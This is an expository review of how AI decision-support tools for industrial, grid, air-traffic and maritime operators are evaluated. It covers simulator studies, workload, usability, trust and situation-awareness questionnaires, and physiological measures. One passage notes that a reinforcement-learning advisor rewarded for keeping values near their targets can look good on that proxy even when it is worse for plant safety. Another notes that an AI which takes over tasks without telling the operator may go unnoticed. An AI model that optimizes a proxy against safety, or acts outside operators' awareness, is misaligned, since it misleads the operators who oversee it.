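
| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
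| Baseline | Unfiltered | On paper | No |
| Prioritised alarms | Less important alarms filtered out | On paper | No |
| On-screen procedures | Filtered | On screen | No |
| AI tool | Filtered | On screen | Yes |

The AI tool detected the fault early, described what it could lead to and listed the steps to recover. The steps resembled the normal procedure, but the tool shortened and adapted them to the current state of the plant.

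Participants faced three faults. The easiest was the failed pressure control described above. In the medium one, the main nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a backup. The backup started slowly, so the operator also had to regulate the methanol pump's power to hold the tank pressure. The hardest was the overheating reactor, which came with an alarm flood. For the two tank faults, a session counted as a success if the plant had not shut down and the pressure was normal or rising at the end. The overheating session counted as a failure if the reactor set off its highest temperature alarm.

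The analysis covers 87 people in groups of 21 to 23. It compares each group only with the next, using p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. With 96 such tests, about five would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone, so results only just below it deserve little weight.

Prioritising the alarms made the clearest difference in the overheating fault. Fewer participants failed in the group with prioritised alarms than in the baseline group (p = 0.034), and that group lasted longer before failing (p = 0.002) but set the cooling less accurately. It also triggered fewer alarms in the pressure fault. In the nitrogen fault, the groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

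Moving the procedures from paper to the screen changed little. Participants with on-screen procedures responded faster to the pressure fault and acknowledged fewer alarms in the overheating fault. In the nitrogen fault, they had fewer "optimal" and fewer "poor" overall grades than the group with paper. The failure rate did not change significantly in any of the three faults.

The AI tool had much larger effects on speed. The next table compares the group that had the tool with the group that had on-screen procedures. A dash means no significant difference.

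| Measure | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Reactor overheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | Shorter | – |
| Response time | – | Shorter | – |
| Recovery time | Shorter | Shorter | Not measured |
| Deviation from setting | – | Smaller | – |
| Alarms triggered | Fewer | Fewer | – |
| Severity of consequence | – | Lower | – |
| Failure rate | – | – | – |

Most of the speed results have p-values that round to zero, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Participants also opened fewer procedures during the pressure fault when they had the tool, presumably because its advice already contained the steps they needed.

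The bottom row matters most for safety. In the pressure fault, almost everyone succeeded, so the tool had few failures to prevent. In the nitrogen fault, the tool made the consequences milder without significantly changing how many sessions failed. This is possible because a session can end with some air in the tank and still count as a success. The overheating fault left plenty of room for improvement, but the only significant difference was that participants with the tool acknowledged more alarms.

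The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on failures. A success rate near 40% among 21 people has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the result does not prove that the tool is useless in a hard case. The experiment did show that the tool helps novices recover faster from faults they mostly manage without it.

Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, described below. For the overheating fault, the models disagree about which group did best:

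| Estimated chance of success, reactor overheats | Baseline | Prioritised alarms | On-screen procedures | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Based on the upper row, the paper recommends prioritised alarms with paper procedures for the most complex situations. The lower row would favour the AI tool. However, the regression has a single coefficient for the group, which amounts to numbering the groups from 1 to 4 and assuming that each added step changes the odds of success in the same direction. It could hardly have shown that support helped at first and then stopped helping.

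The Bayesian network can show such a pattern, but its estimates are not observed success rates either. For the nitrogen fault, it estimates a success rate of 69% for the baseline group and 87% for the group with prioritised alarms, although a direct test of the failures found no sign of a difference (p = 0.81). The study also did not directly compare the AI group with the baseline group or with the group that had prioritised alarms and paper. The order of the groups in the hardest fault is therefore still unclear.

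### The reinforcement-learning study at the same plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report more favourable results in a related paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They compared 47 participants, some with an AI tool and some without, in simulated formaldehyde production. In the scenarios considered, participants with the tool handled the faults better, felt less workload and had better situation awareness. They call their analysis exploratory.

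Their tool has two parts. An influence diagram, which is a network of possible causes, actions and consequences drawn up from expert knowledge, detects the fault. For each available action, the diagram weighs how good the result would be under each possible cause by how probable that cause is, and picks the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, hⱼ) · P(hⱼ | evidence)

U is the value of taking action a if hⱼ is the true cause, and P is the probability of that cause given the current readings. The second part is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program trained by trial and error in the simulator. It activates once the diagram detects a fault, then calculates the exact control values to recommend.

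The agent's training has a consequence for the choice of measures. It can earn its reward by keeping process values close to their targets:

reward = −Σ |yᵢ − targetᵢ|

An AI agent may learn to keep process values close to their targets. If testers score operators on the same measure, an operator who copies the agent's advice will tend to score well, even if it would have been better to let one value drift and protect the reactor. An independent measure, such as the severity of the consequence, gives a fairer test.

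Abbas and colleagues also looked at differences within the AI group. Some participants took their information from the on-screen procedures, some from the AI's advice and some from both. An average for the whole group therefore combines participants who used the AI's advice with participants who had it on the screen but didn't use it.

It is unclear whether the two papers share participants. Both come from the same European project, CISC, both use the formaldehyde simulator, and several people worked on both. The second paper's comparison with and without AI could correspond to the last two groups of the larger experiment, but those groups had 46 members before exclusions and 42 after, not 47. Until the project clarifies this, it is safer not to count the 47 as additional participants or the second paper's results as independent confirmation of the first's.

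### Which behaviours predicted a correct response?

Amazu and colleagues next asked whether the logs could predict who would fail. Their logistic regression calculates the probability of failure from the logged measures:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

Each x is a measure, such as the number of alarms, and each β is its weight. A positive weight means that higher values go with more failures. A stepwise procedure adds and removes measures until no further change improves the model. The Bayesian network instead estimates how often each value occurs in failed and in successful sessions, allows for some links between the measures, and combines these frequencies into a probability.

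The number of alarms and the type of fault were the strongest predictors in both models. Response time and the number of process screens opened also helped in both, while the number of alarms acknowledged helped only in the Bayesian network and reaction time helped in neither. How quickly operators first switched to manual control was unrelated to whether they saved the plant, although it is probably the easiest measure to take from a log.

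Some of the relationships are counterintuitive. In the first regression, before the stepwise selection, longer response times were associated with fewer failures, very likely because a long time in the overheating fault means that the operator went that long without a failure. Opening more screens was also associated with fewer failures. The number of acknowledged alarms is harder to interpret, because a high count may come from an operator who keeps up with the alarms or from one whose plant is producing too many. Testers should at least divide it by the number of alarms triggered.

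The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of sessions correctly and the stepwise regression 86%. In an average test set of 82 sessions, the network correctly predicted 18 of 23 failures and wrongly predicted failure in three or four other sessions. Always predicting success would be correct in 72% of sessions. Predicting failure only when the reactor overheats would be correct in about 82%, based on the network's own estimates. Using the logged behaviour therefore improves accuracy by perhaps four to seven percentage points over knowing only which fault occurred. In a real plant, the type of fault would not be available as an input to the model when the first alarm sounds.

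Part of the remaining accuracy comes from measures that already contain the outcome. The models use the number of alarms over the whole session, which in the overheating fault includes the alarm that defines failure. Response time in that fault ends when the temperature shoots up, so it can't be known before then. To warn a supervisor in time, a model would have to work with the first few minutes of the log. Amazu and colleagues list their use of static models as a limitation and plan to use models that update during the event.

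### Can plant logs replace sensors?

Amazu and colleagues propose logs as an alternative to eye trackers and caps that measure brain activity, which operators may find too intrusive for daily work. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that logs carry some information about whether a session will end well. The paper does not compare predictions from logs with predictions from sensors, but a direct comparison should be possible because the project also collected sensor data during the sessions.

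Logs can't distinguish an operator who studies the right screen for two minutes without touching anything from one who is looking out of the window. Eye tracking could, and heart-rate measurements might reveal strain before it affects any action. Earlier work suggests that workload is also hard to infer from logs, even when speech data are added. Amazu and colleagues cite a study at the Halden research facility in which a model using plant data, interaction data and features of the operators' speech identified the level of workload correctly in 61% of cases for crews, and in about 72% when it was trained on a single operator.

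Questionnaires did not improve accuracy either. When Amazu and colleagues added participants' answers about workload and situation awareness to the regression, it classified 84% of sessions correctly, slightly fewer than before. It selected both answers but dropped the numbers of alarms and screens, so the answers and the logs probably contain much of the same information.

Records from real plants are also worse than those from simulators. The experimenters knew exactly when each fault began, but in a real plant a valve may stick for an hour before any sign appears. Testers would have to measure reaction time from the first alarm, so two events with the same reaction time could differ greatly in how long the fault had existed. Even in the simulator, the log included opened procedures only for the two groups that had them on screen. Amazu and colleagues also mention a gas company whose data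 storage made it difficult to extract useful measures of behaviour.

The main obstacle to applying the prediction models elsewhere is that they were trained on students. Students who opened more screens tended to succeed more often, perhaps because those who opened few had missed something. An operator with 20 years at the same plant may open only one screen because it is the right one, and a model trained on students could flag that operator as likely to fail. Experienced operators may also benefit less from the AI tool if they already know the recovery steps it lists. Plants that want to use their logs to predict performance should first fit the model to their own operators and test it on people whose sessions were not used to fit it. The paper describes random splits of the data but no separation by participant, so the same student may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

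## How are workload, situation awareness, trust and usability measured?

Testers can question operators or record physiological signals to find out how hard the operators had to work, what they understood and whether they trusted the tool, none of which a log of clicks and alarms can show.

Both approaches have weaknesses. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from a European aviation project, lists criteria for a good measure. A workload measure, for instance, should respond to changes in workload but not to other changes. It should also work over the whole range from boredom to overload without disturbing the task. No single measure meets all these criteria, so SafeTeam recommends combining several.

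Five questionnaires and question methods come up again and again:

| Instrument | Subject | When operators answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Workload | Right after a scenario | 0 to 100, higher means more demanding |
| System Usability Scale | Usability | After the last scenario, before any discussion | 0 to 100, higher is better |
| SAGAT | Situation awareness | During a scenario, while the simulation stands still | Share of correct answers |
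| SART | Situation awareness | Right after a scenario | −14 to 46, higher is better |
| Madsen and Gregor | Trust | After enough use to form an opinion | One average for each of five aspects |

### NASA-TLX for workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) consists of six ratings. Operators mark each one on a line with 20 steps, which testers read as 0 to 100. In the original version, operators then go through all 15 possible pairs of the six dimensions and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times they picked it:

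Weighted score = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

Many testers skip the pairs and take the plain average, known as raw TLX. An operator who has just dealt with the overloaded line 14 might answer like this:

| Dimension | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
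| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |

The same operator's answers give a weighted score of 920 / 15 = 61 and a raw score of 47.5. The raw score rises to 55 if the testers drop physical demand because the operator sits at a desk.

Operators make mistakes on the performance line because its good end is on the left. An operator who overlooks this and marks 70 instead of 30 adds almost seven points to the raw score.

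A single rating after 25 minutes also hides peaks. Two minutes of overload in an otherwise quiet session may matter more for safety than steady moderate work, but the quiet session can easily get the lower workload score. The score also doesn't show where the work came from. In the formaldehyde study by Abbas and colleagues, the group with the AI tool felt less workload overall, yet participants tended to rate the AI itself as additional work. Both can be true if the tool saves more effort than it adds. Testers have to ask about the tool separately to find out whether it does.

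### The System Usability Scale

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, and users answer each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones negative. A positive statement earns the answer minus 1, and a negative one earns 5 minus the answer. Testers add up the points and multiply by 2.5. The statements below are paraphrased:

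| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help to use it | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8. It is awkward to use | 3 | 2 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
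| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 29, which gives a score of 72.5. This is not a percentage. A common reference value is 68, roughly the average over many published tests, but most of those tests concerned websites and ordinary software. Some statements in the questionnaire are also poorly suited to control rooms. Operators may not want to use an emergency tool often, and it doesn't matter whether most people could learn it quickly if only trained operators will use it.

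A SUS score doesn't show which part of the screen causes trouble or whether the plans on it are good. A tool could get an excellent score for clearly presenting Plan B, which requires switching in the substation where the crew is working. The next section gives the questionnaire scores for GridOptions.

### Two ways to measure situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) works like a surprise quiz. Testers freeze the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask a few questions. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulator. The questions should cover all three parts of situation awareness. In the test case with line 14, testers who freeze the session at 12:50 might ask:

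- How heavily loaded is line 14 now? (perceiving)
- Which single failure would overload it? (understanding)
- What would its N-1 loading be at 15:00 if the wind reached 1,000 megawatts and nobody acted? (anticipating)

Testers need to decide in advance how close an answer has to be to count as right, for example within five percentage points for a loading. If 12 operators each answer the second question in three freezes and 27 of the 36 answers are right, the score for that question is 75%. Reporting each question separately is better because a total could hide that no operator had thought about the wind, even if all of them knew the present loading.

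SAGAT partly measures memory. An operator who knows where to find a loading has little reason to memorise it, and will do badly once the screens go blank. The freeze also gives the operator a break, and it can't be done on a real grid. The questions can also hint at what to check. An operator who is asked "Where is a crew working?" at 12:45 will probably open the maintenance log right afterwards, so testers should save that question for the end.

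Abbas and colleagues used a related method called the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). Testers ask the operator questions while the screens stay on, and time the answers. An operator with a good grasp of the situation should answer quickly, by either knowing the answer or knowing where to look. Situation awareness on this measure was higher among participants who paid more attention to the AI's recommendations and among those who understood the AI better. These are correlations, so the AI may have made people more aware, or alert people may have made better use of the AI.

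In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves. They give ten ratings from 1 to 7, which testers add up in three groups. Demand (D) covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply (S) covers how alert the operator was, how well the operator concentrated and divided attention, and how much mental capacity was left over. Understanding (U) covers the amount and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The formula is:

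SART = U − (D − S)

Suppose an operator without the tool has U = 13, D = 15 and S = 20, which gives a score of 18. With the tool, demand (D) falls to 10 while U and S stay the same, so the score rises to 23. The operator understands the situation no better than before. The score rose because the situation felt less demanding, which is much closer to what people usually mean by workload.

Self-rating of situation awareness has a more basic problem, because operators can't know what they have missed. An operator who never opened the maintenance log may confirm Plan B, feel fully informed and rate every part of understanding at 7. SART is quick and works after a real shift, but it mostly measures how confident operators are in their awareness. A high SART score with a low SAGAT score is a useful finding in itself, because an overconfident operator has little reason to check.

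### Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire

Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire has 25 statements, five for each of five aspects of trust. Three aspects concern what the user thinks of the tool's reliability, its technical competence and their own understanding of it. The other two, faith and personal attachment, are closer to feelings. Faith means believing the tool's advice without being able to confirm it, and personal attachment means liking to use the tool and missing it when it is gone. Users rate their agreement with each statement, and testers average the five ratings for each aspect.

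The separate averages are more useful than the overall average. On a scale from 1 to 5, one operator might score 4.2 for reliability, 4.0 for competence, 2.2 for understanding, 4.4 for faith and 2.0 for attachment. The overall average is 3.4, the same as for a colleague who scores 3.4 on everything. But the first operator has faith in a tool he or she doesn't understand, which is a warning sign in a control room.

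A high trust score is a good result only if the tool deserves that trust, which the questionnaire cannot establish. The score also doesn't show whether operators act on the tool's advice. Trust can differ greatly between the tenth correct plan and the first bad one, and a single questionnaire at the end of the day mixes the two. Repeating 25 statements after every scenario would tire operators, so testers who want to follow trust over time usually need a shorter form.

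### Why scores from altered versions don't compare

Testers often adapt questionnaires. Published control-room studies, for instance, have used NASA-TLX with both six-point and ten-point scales. If an operator answers 4, that is above the middle of the first scale and below the middle of the second. Testers can convert an answer x on a scale from 1 to k into a number from 0 to 100:

Converted answer = 100 × (x − 1) / (k − 1)

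The 4 then becomes 60 on the six-point scale and 33 on the ten-point scale. The conversion lines up the ends of the two scales, but it can't restore the detail lost on the coarser one. Each step on a six-point scale is worth 20 points, so an operator whose workload falls slightly may well tick the same box as before. People also use long and short scales differently. For example, some avoid the extreme answers, which make up a larger share of a short scale.

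Changing a scale's wording can distort results more than changing its number of steps. Instant Self-Assessment (ISA) is normally a one-question workload rating from 1 to 5 that controllers give every few minutes. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026), a study with professional air traffic controllers, a window labelled ISA popped up every minute but asked how satisfied they were with their handling of the traffic. A 5 therefore meant that the controller was very satisfied, when it would usually mean that the controller was close to overload.

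Comparisons within a study are fair if everyone fills in the same version. A drop from 55 to 45 on a study's own version of the NASA-TLX is evidence that the tool reduced workload in that test, but it is not a reason to prefer the tool to one that scored 50 in another study. Papers should therefore include the exact statements, answer options and calculation.

### Trust and explanation scales in a maritime survey

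Ship's officers judge whether another vessel will come too close, much as air traffic controllers do with aircraft. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked seafarers about an AI assistant that recommends how to avoid a collision. They recruited through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half of them were captains or officers of the watch, and some were students.

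Participants saw still images of two situations. The first was a clear encounter, and the second was crowded, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. The images also showed the assistant's recommendation, and in the first situation they included scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance rather than using a working AI, and all of them were correct.

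After each situation, participants filled in two questionnaires. The first used 11 of the 12 statements from a widely used trust questionnaire, with five answer options instead of seven. The second had eight statements adapted from a scale for rating AI explanations.

Trust hardly differed between the two situations (p = 0.94), which isn't surprising because the assistant never made a mistake. Participants tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious (median answer 2 out of 5) but were neutral about positive statements (median 3). Trust did not differ significantly by age or experience, though age came close in the crowded situation (p = 0.06), and the age groups, with 10 to 19 people each, were too small to rule out a difference.

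Jirak and colleagues mistakenly write that they reversed the positively worded statements so that a high score means more trust. Reversing those statements would make a high score mean less trust. The comparisons are the same either way.

A bigger problem was that answers to the statements in the explanation scale were only weakly related. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely answers to a scale's statements go together, and testers often want at least 0.7. It was above 0.9 for trust in both situations but only 0.63 and 0.61 for explanations. These values correspond to an average correlation of about 0.5 between two trust statements and less than 0.2 between two explanation statements. A further analysis found three factors in the explanation answers. An officer can find the output easy to understand, think it useless and intend to override it, so one average over all eight statements means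 very little. The abstract describes the explanation ratings as more sensitive to the situation than the trust ratings, but the direct comparison found no significant difference there either.

Participants were much more specific when they could write freely. They worried about faulty sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, encounters that develop in several stages, more alarms on the bridge, and junior officers who never learn to judge traffic. The trust scale covers general reliability but not the conditions under which the assistant would become unreliable, and neither scale covers the loss of skill. This is a good reason to add open questions. It is weaker evidence against the standard scales, because Jirak and colleagues had altered both and nobody used a real assistant that could fail.

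### What the heart can reveal

Operators answer questionnaires after the fact and may adjust their answers to look competent. SafeTeam also mentions memory lapses and large differences between individuals. Signals from the body avoid some of these problems because sensors record them continuously without interrupting the operator. Mental effort and stress change how the nervous system regulates the body, but so do many other things.

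In a healthy heart, the time between beats keeps changing because the vagus nerve slows the heart more when a person breathes out than when they breathe in. During mental effort or stress, the nerve's influence usually weakens and the beats become more regular, so lower heart-rate variability is a common sign of higher workload.

Testers usually calculate it in one of two ways, with RRᵢ as the i-th interval between normal heartbeats and n as the number of intervals:

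SDNN = √( Σ (RRᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1) )

RMSSD = √( Σ (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² / (n − 1) )

SDNN is the standard deviation of all the intervals, including slow drifts. RMSSD is based on the change from one interval to the next, so it mainly reflects the fast influence of the vagus nerve. For five intervals of 800, 820, 790, 830 and 810 milliseconds, SDNN is about 16 and RMSSD about 29. If the same intervals came in rising order, SDNN would still be 16, but RMSSD would fall to 10.

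SDNN tends to grow with the length of the recording, so a value from five minutes can't be compared with one from a whole shift. Age, fitness, posture, caffeine and medication also affect the results, so testers should compare each operator's values with that operator's own resting values, not with those of other operators. If the recording misses a single beat, two intervals appear as one long interval, which inflates both measures.

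Breathing can even reverse the expected result. In *Exploring the Nexus Between Physical and Mental Health*, SDNN and RMSSD were higher during stress, and the study suggests that participants may have changed their breathing, deliberately or not. It still concludes that such measures can be reliable markers of stress. That seems too optimistic unless testers also record breathing, because a measure that can rise or fall under stress is hard to interpret.

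### The dispute over LF/HF

A third measure splits heart-rate variation by frequency. Low-frequency power (LF) covers waves of 0.04 to 0.15 hertz, about one every 7 to 25 seconds. High-frequency power (HF) covers 0.15 to 0.40 hertz. Many studies divide LF by HF and treat a higher ratio as a sign of stress or workload. The traditional argument is that LF reflects the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, while HF reflects the vagus nerve, which calms it.

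Physiologists dispute the first half of that argument. The vagus nerve and the reflexes that keep blood pressure steady also contribute to LF, so the ratio can't be a simple balance between stress and calm. The second half depends on how fast a person breathes. The breathing wave counts as HF at 12 breaths a minute (0.20 hertz) but as LF at eight (0.13 hertz).

The LF/HF ratio on its own is poor evidence that a tool made work easier or harder, because a change in breathing can alter it. Suppose an air traffic controller has an LF power of 600 and an HF power of 400, of which 300 comes from breathing. The ratio is 1.5. The controller then starts talking to pilots and breathes more slowly. If the 300 moves from HF to LF, the powers become 900 and 100, and the ratio rises to 9 with no change in workload. Controllers talk for much of their job, and more so in busy periods, so researchers could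 easily mistake this error for a workload effect. RMSSD also depends on breathing, but it doesn't rest on the disputed idea of a balance between sympathetic and parasympathetic activity.

### Eyes, brain and skin

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. In the test case with the crew in Elm substation, a tracker could show whether the operator looked at the right line of the maintenance log, which a record of opened windows can't. But an operator may look at the entry without noticing what it says, for example while thinking about Plan A. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light, so the effect of switching from a white spreadsheet to a dark grid diagram can be mistaken for mental effort. Several screens, glasses and head movements also make recording harder.

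Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp. Slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to increase as people concentrate, while alpha waves further back tend to decrease. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* turns this into a ratio:

Mental workload = frontal theta / parietal high alpha

The researchers adjusted the frequency bands to each controller, using a one-minute recording with eyes closed. Even so, theta can also increase when people are sleepy, which is nearly the opposite of being overloaded.

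Brain recordings need a lot of cleaning. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* excluded three of its 20 controllers because of technical faults. On average, 20% of the remaining one-second segments contained disturbances such as muscle activity, and the study replaced them with values calculated from the rest. It found a high correlation between its combined brain measure and performance. However, the performance score included the controllers' own satisfaction ratings and how fast they answered the pop-up window, so it did not purely measure how well they handled traffic. The study also defined "effort" as frontal theta alone, which is the numerator of its workload ratio, so the two will often rise together and are not independent evidence.

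Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, which simple wearable sensors can measure. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) combined skin conductance with heart signals and tested the model on people whose data had not been used to train it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares classified correctly in each category, was 70% for stress and 72% for effort. This is better than guessing, but it could produce many false warnings in a control room. If the model is right 70% of the time in both stressed and calm minutes, and an operator is stressed in 10 of 100 minutes, it would flag 7 stressed minutes and 27 calm ones, so about four in five warnings would be false.

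Some signals change direction as demands increase. According to SafeTeam, people breathe more shallowly under stress and mental effort, but generally more deeply when demands become very high. A test that compared only a calm scenario with an extreme one could miss the effect.

### CODA and AI4REALNET

Several European projects aim to use such signals both to adapt the system while people work and to test it afterwards. TRUSTY's *Report on the methodology of Human factors countermeasures for HMI and UX* (2025) describes using EEG and skin sensors for this purpose, to measure stress and mental load in remote air traffic towers. CODA, the Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant, has progressed to a human-in-the-loop simulation.

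CODA estimates a controller's present and future workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. It combines these estimates with the expected traffic to propose handing certain flights to an AI. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller approves each proposal. At the higher level, the system assigns the flights itself, and the controller can take them back.

Four controllers tested the system in Madrid in March 2025, with people playing the pilots by radio. Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, eased off in another, and came in two sharp peaks in a third. Bonelli (2026), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the flights the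 AI was handling, though the need to monitor would remain even with practice.

The later account doesn't support the claim, made in an earlier announcement by CODA (2025), that workload improved. The later account is more detailed and so safer to rely on.

With four participants, even the positive results are tentative. If the system had no effect and each controller were equally likely to do better or worse with it, all four would still do better in one test out of 16. Many measurements per person can make a difference statistically significant, but they show more about these four people than about controllers in general. CODA also used estimates of mental state both to decide when to help and to judge whether the help worked, so errors in the estimates would affect both. The count of conflicts is more convincing in this respect because it doesn't depend on the sensors.

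Predicting mental states was harder than measuring them. Bonelli describes the real-time EEG assessment as reliable for all four states. The workload and fatigue forecasts matched expectations reasonably well, but the stress and vigilance forecasts were less accurate and changed too little over time.

AI4REALNET's module for estimating stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram is at an earlier stage. Both algorithms are personalised, which makes sense because hearts differ so much. Presumably, each operator therefore has to provide recordings first. AI4REALNET names earlier work on ill people as the state of the art for estimating cognitive performance, so evidence from healthy operators at work would be particularly valuable. The project has described the methods but not their accuracy, and CORDIS's summary gives no results from the heart signals.

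In AI4REALNET, the AI is meant to adjust its own level of autonomy without asking the operator anything, in the hope of increasing trust and acceptance. But this could also reduce both. If the module mistakes a lively phone call for stress and the AI takes over a task, the operator may not know why, or may not notice at first. A test of this module should therefore include deliberate false readings.

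### When the operator and the sensors disagree

An operator might rate the workload of a session at 30 out of 100 even though RMSSD fell well below its resting value and the EEG ratio rose. The sensors measure heartbeats and voltages, which testers then interpret as workload, so the sensor result is not necessarily more reliable than the operator's rating. SafeTeam also notes that more arousal could mean stress, engagement or surprise.

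Several explanations are possible, and testers can check most of them:

| Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The signal reflects speech, movement or light | Record breathing and sound, and compare with a calm period in which the operator also talks |
| The rating and the signal cover different periods | Ask for short ratings during the session and compare them with the same minutes of the recording |
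| The operator worked hard but had capacity to spare | Add a second task and see whether performance drops |
| The operator is playing down the strain | Ask again in confidence, without the employer seeing the answer |

Operators also sometimes report high workload while the signals stay flat, perhaps because a clumsy interface annoyed them without being mentally demanding, or because they had given up trying. Heart rate and self-report also did not match in the ACAT study, described in a later section.

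Averaging the two results into one workload score would hide their disagreement and describe neither. If the checks don't settle the matter, the test has shown only that the operator experienced the work as easy and had physical signs of activation. It has not established whether the tool reduced workload. Which result matters more depends on the decision. Operators who find a tool exhausting may stop using it, regardless of their heart data. But testing whether they could cope with a second fault requires a scenario that includes one, because neither ratings nor heart data can replace it.

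Testers should choose their main measure before the first session, as with the other criteria in a test case. If they choose afterwards from ratings, pupil size, heart rate and brain waves, they will often find a measure that gives the result they wanted.

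## Can the steps of the interaction be scored?

To see how an operator gets from a first look at the screen to a decision, researchers can split the interaction into small steps and compare the steps operators take with the steps the designers expected. Workload ratings and heart data, which describe the operator's state, don't show this process, and neither do penalty scores, which describe the state of the grid. TenneT tried the step-by-step comparison with its congestion tool, GridOptions.

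### The Joint Control Framework

The way of writing down the steps comes from research on air traffic control. In *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) proposed the Joint Control Framework, which describes an episode of work using three kinds of steps. In a perception, the operator takes in information. In a decision, the operator works out what is going on or what to do. In an action, the operator changes something. Analysts place each step on a timeline and at one of six levels. The examples below follow those for congestion management in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*:

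| Level | Question | Example in a grid control room |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Frames | Why? | Recognising that this is a congestion problem and not a voltage problem |
| 5 Goals | Why? | Avoiding overloads, having a backup plan |
| 4 Values | What? | Weighing safety against efficiency |
| 3 Generic | What? | A substation layout that operators can reuse on similar days |
| 2 Implementation | How? | Carrying out a specific plan within the limits of equipment and colleagues |
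| 1 Physical | How? | The position and status of one line or breaker |

Lundberg and Johansson illustrate this with a controller in a simulated airport tower who clears an aircraft to land. The controller finds the aircraft on the radar display (perception, level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (decision, level 6). Next, the controller reads the wind (perception, level 1), judges whether it suits the planned landing (decision, level 3) and reports the wind to the pilot (action, level 1). Finally, the controller scans the runway, sees that it is free and gives the clearance.

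All the perceptions in this episode are at level 1, but the decisions go up to level 6, so the controller has to work out the overall situation from individual positions and readings. Lundberg and Johansson contrast this with a prototype for managing drones over a city, in which a coloured map shows congestion directly at level 4 and the controller can set a limit on it at that level. However, a controller who doubts the map has to trace the congestion back to individual drones.

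A control's level depends on what it affects. A lever that sets the speed of one vehicle belongs at level 1, while a lever that sets how the automation balances two goals belongs at level 4, even though both are physical objects.

### What operators do in GridOptions

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine substations whose layout operators can change. Inside a substation, the lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the bars. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two. A strategy in GridOptions is a schedule of the grid's layout for every time step of the next day, with at most three couplers open at once.

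The tool looks for strategies with low line loadings in both the N and the N-1 state. It also favours strategies that switch rarely, change little at a time and leave few couplers open. These aims conflict, so the tool offers several strategies with different trade-offs. An overview table shows each strategy's highest loading over the day, in yellow or red where it passes a warning threshold. From there, operators can open a table of individual lines or a drawing of the switches in each substation.

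At first, TenneT used a fixed shortlist of strategies and recalculated only their loadings for each day. Generating new strategies daily took too long, and operators would have had to understand each one before using it. The developers revised the list less often, for example once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators.

The evaluation published in 2025 describes the use of GridOptions as a sequence of 20 steps. This table shows ten of them, with their original numbers:

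| Step | What the operator does | Kind | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides to check the next day for congestion | Decision | 6 Frames |
| 4 | Selects the forecast data | Action | 1 Physical |
| 5 | Looks at the overview for the default layout | Perception | 3 Generic |
| 6 | Identifies the congested hours | Decision | 4 Values |
| 9 | Looks at individual lines | Perception | 1 Physical |
| 11 | Decides that the grid needs remedial action | Decision | 5 Goals |
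| 13 | Looks at the overview for other strategies | Perception | 3 Generic |
| 14 | Picks the best strategy | Decision | 4 Values |
| 17 | Looks at individual lines under that strategy | Perception | 1 Physical |
| 20 | Looks at the exact switching actions | Perception | 1 Physical |

Half of the omitted steps are clicks that open the tool or one of its views. The evaluation labels these clicks "Tool" and assigns them to none of the six levels. Steps 13 to 18 follow the same pattern as steps 5 to 10, because operators inspect a possible solution the same way they inspected the problem.

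The sequence covers how operators examine the advice. It ends when they look at the switching actions and has no step for confirming, changing or rejecting a strategy.

### Two scores for a sequence of steps

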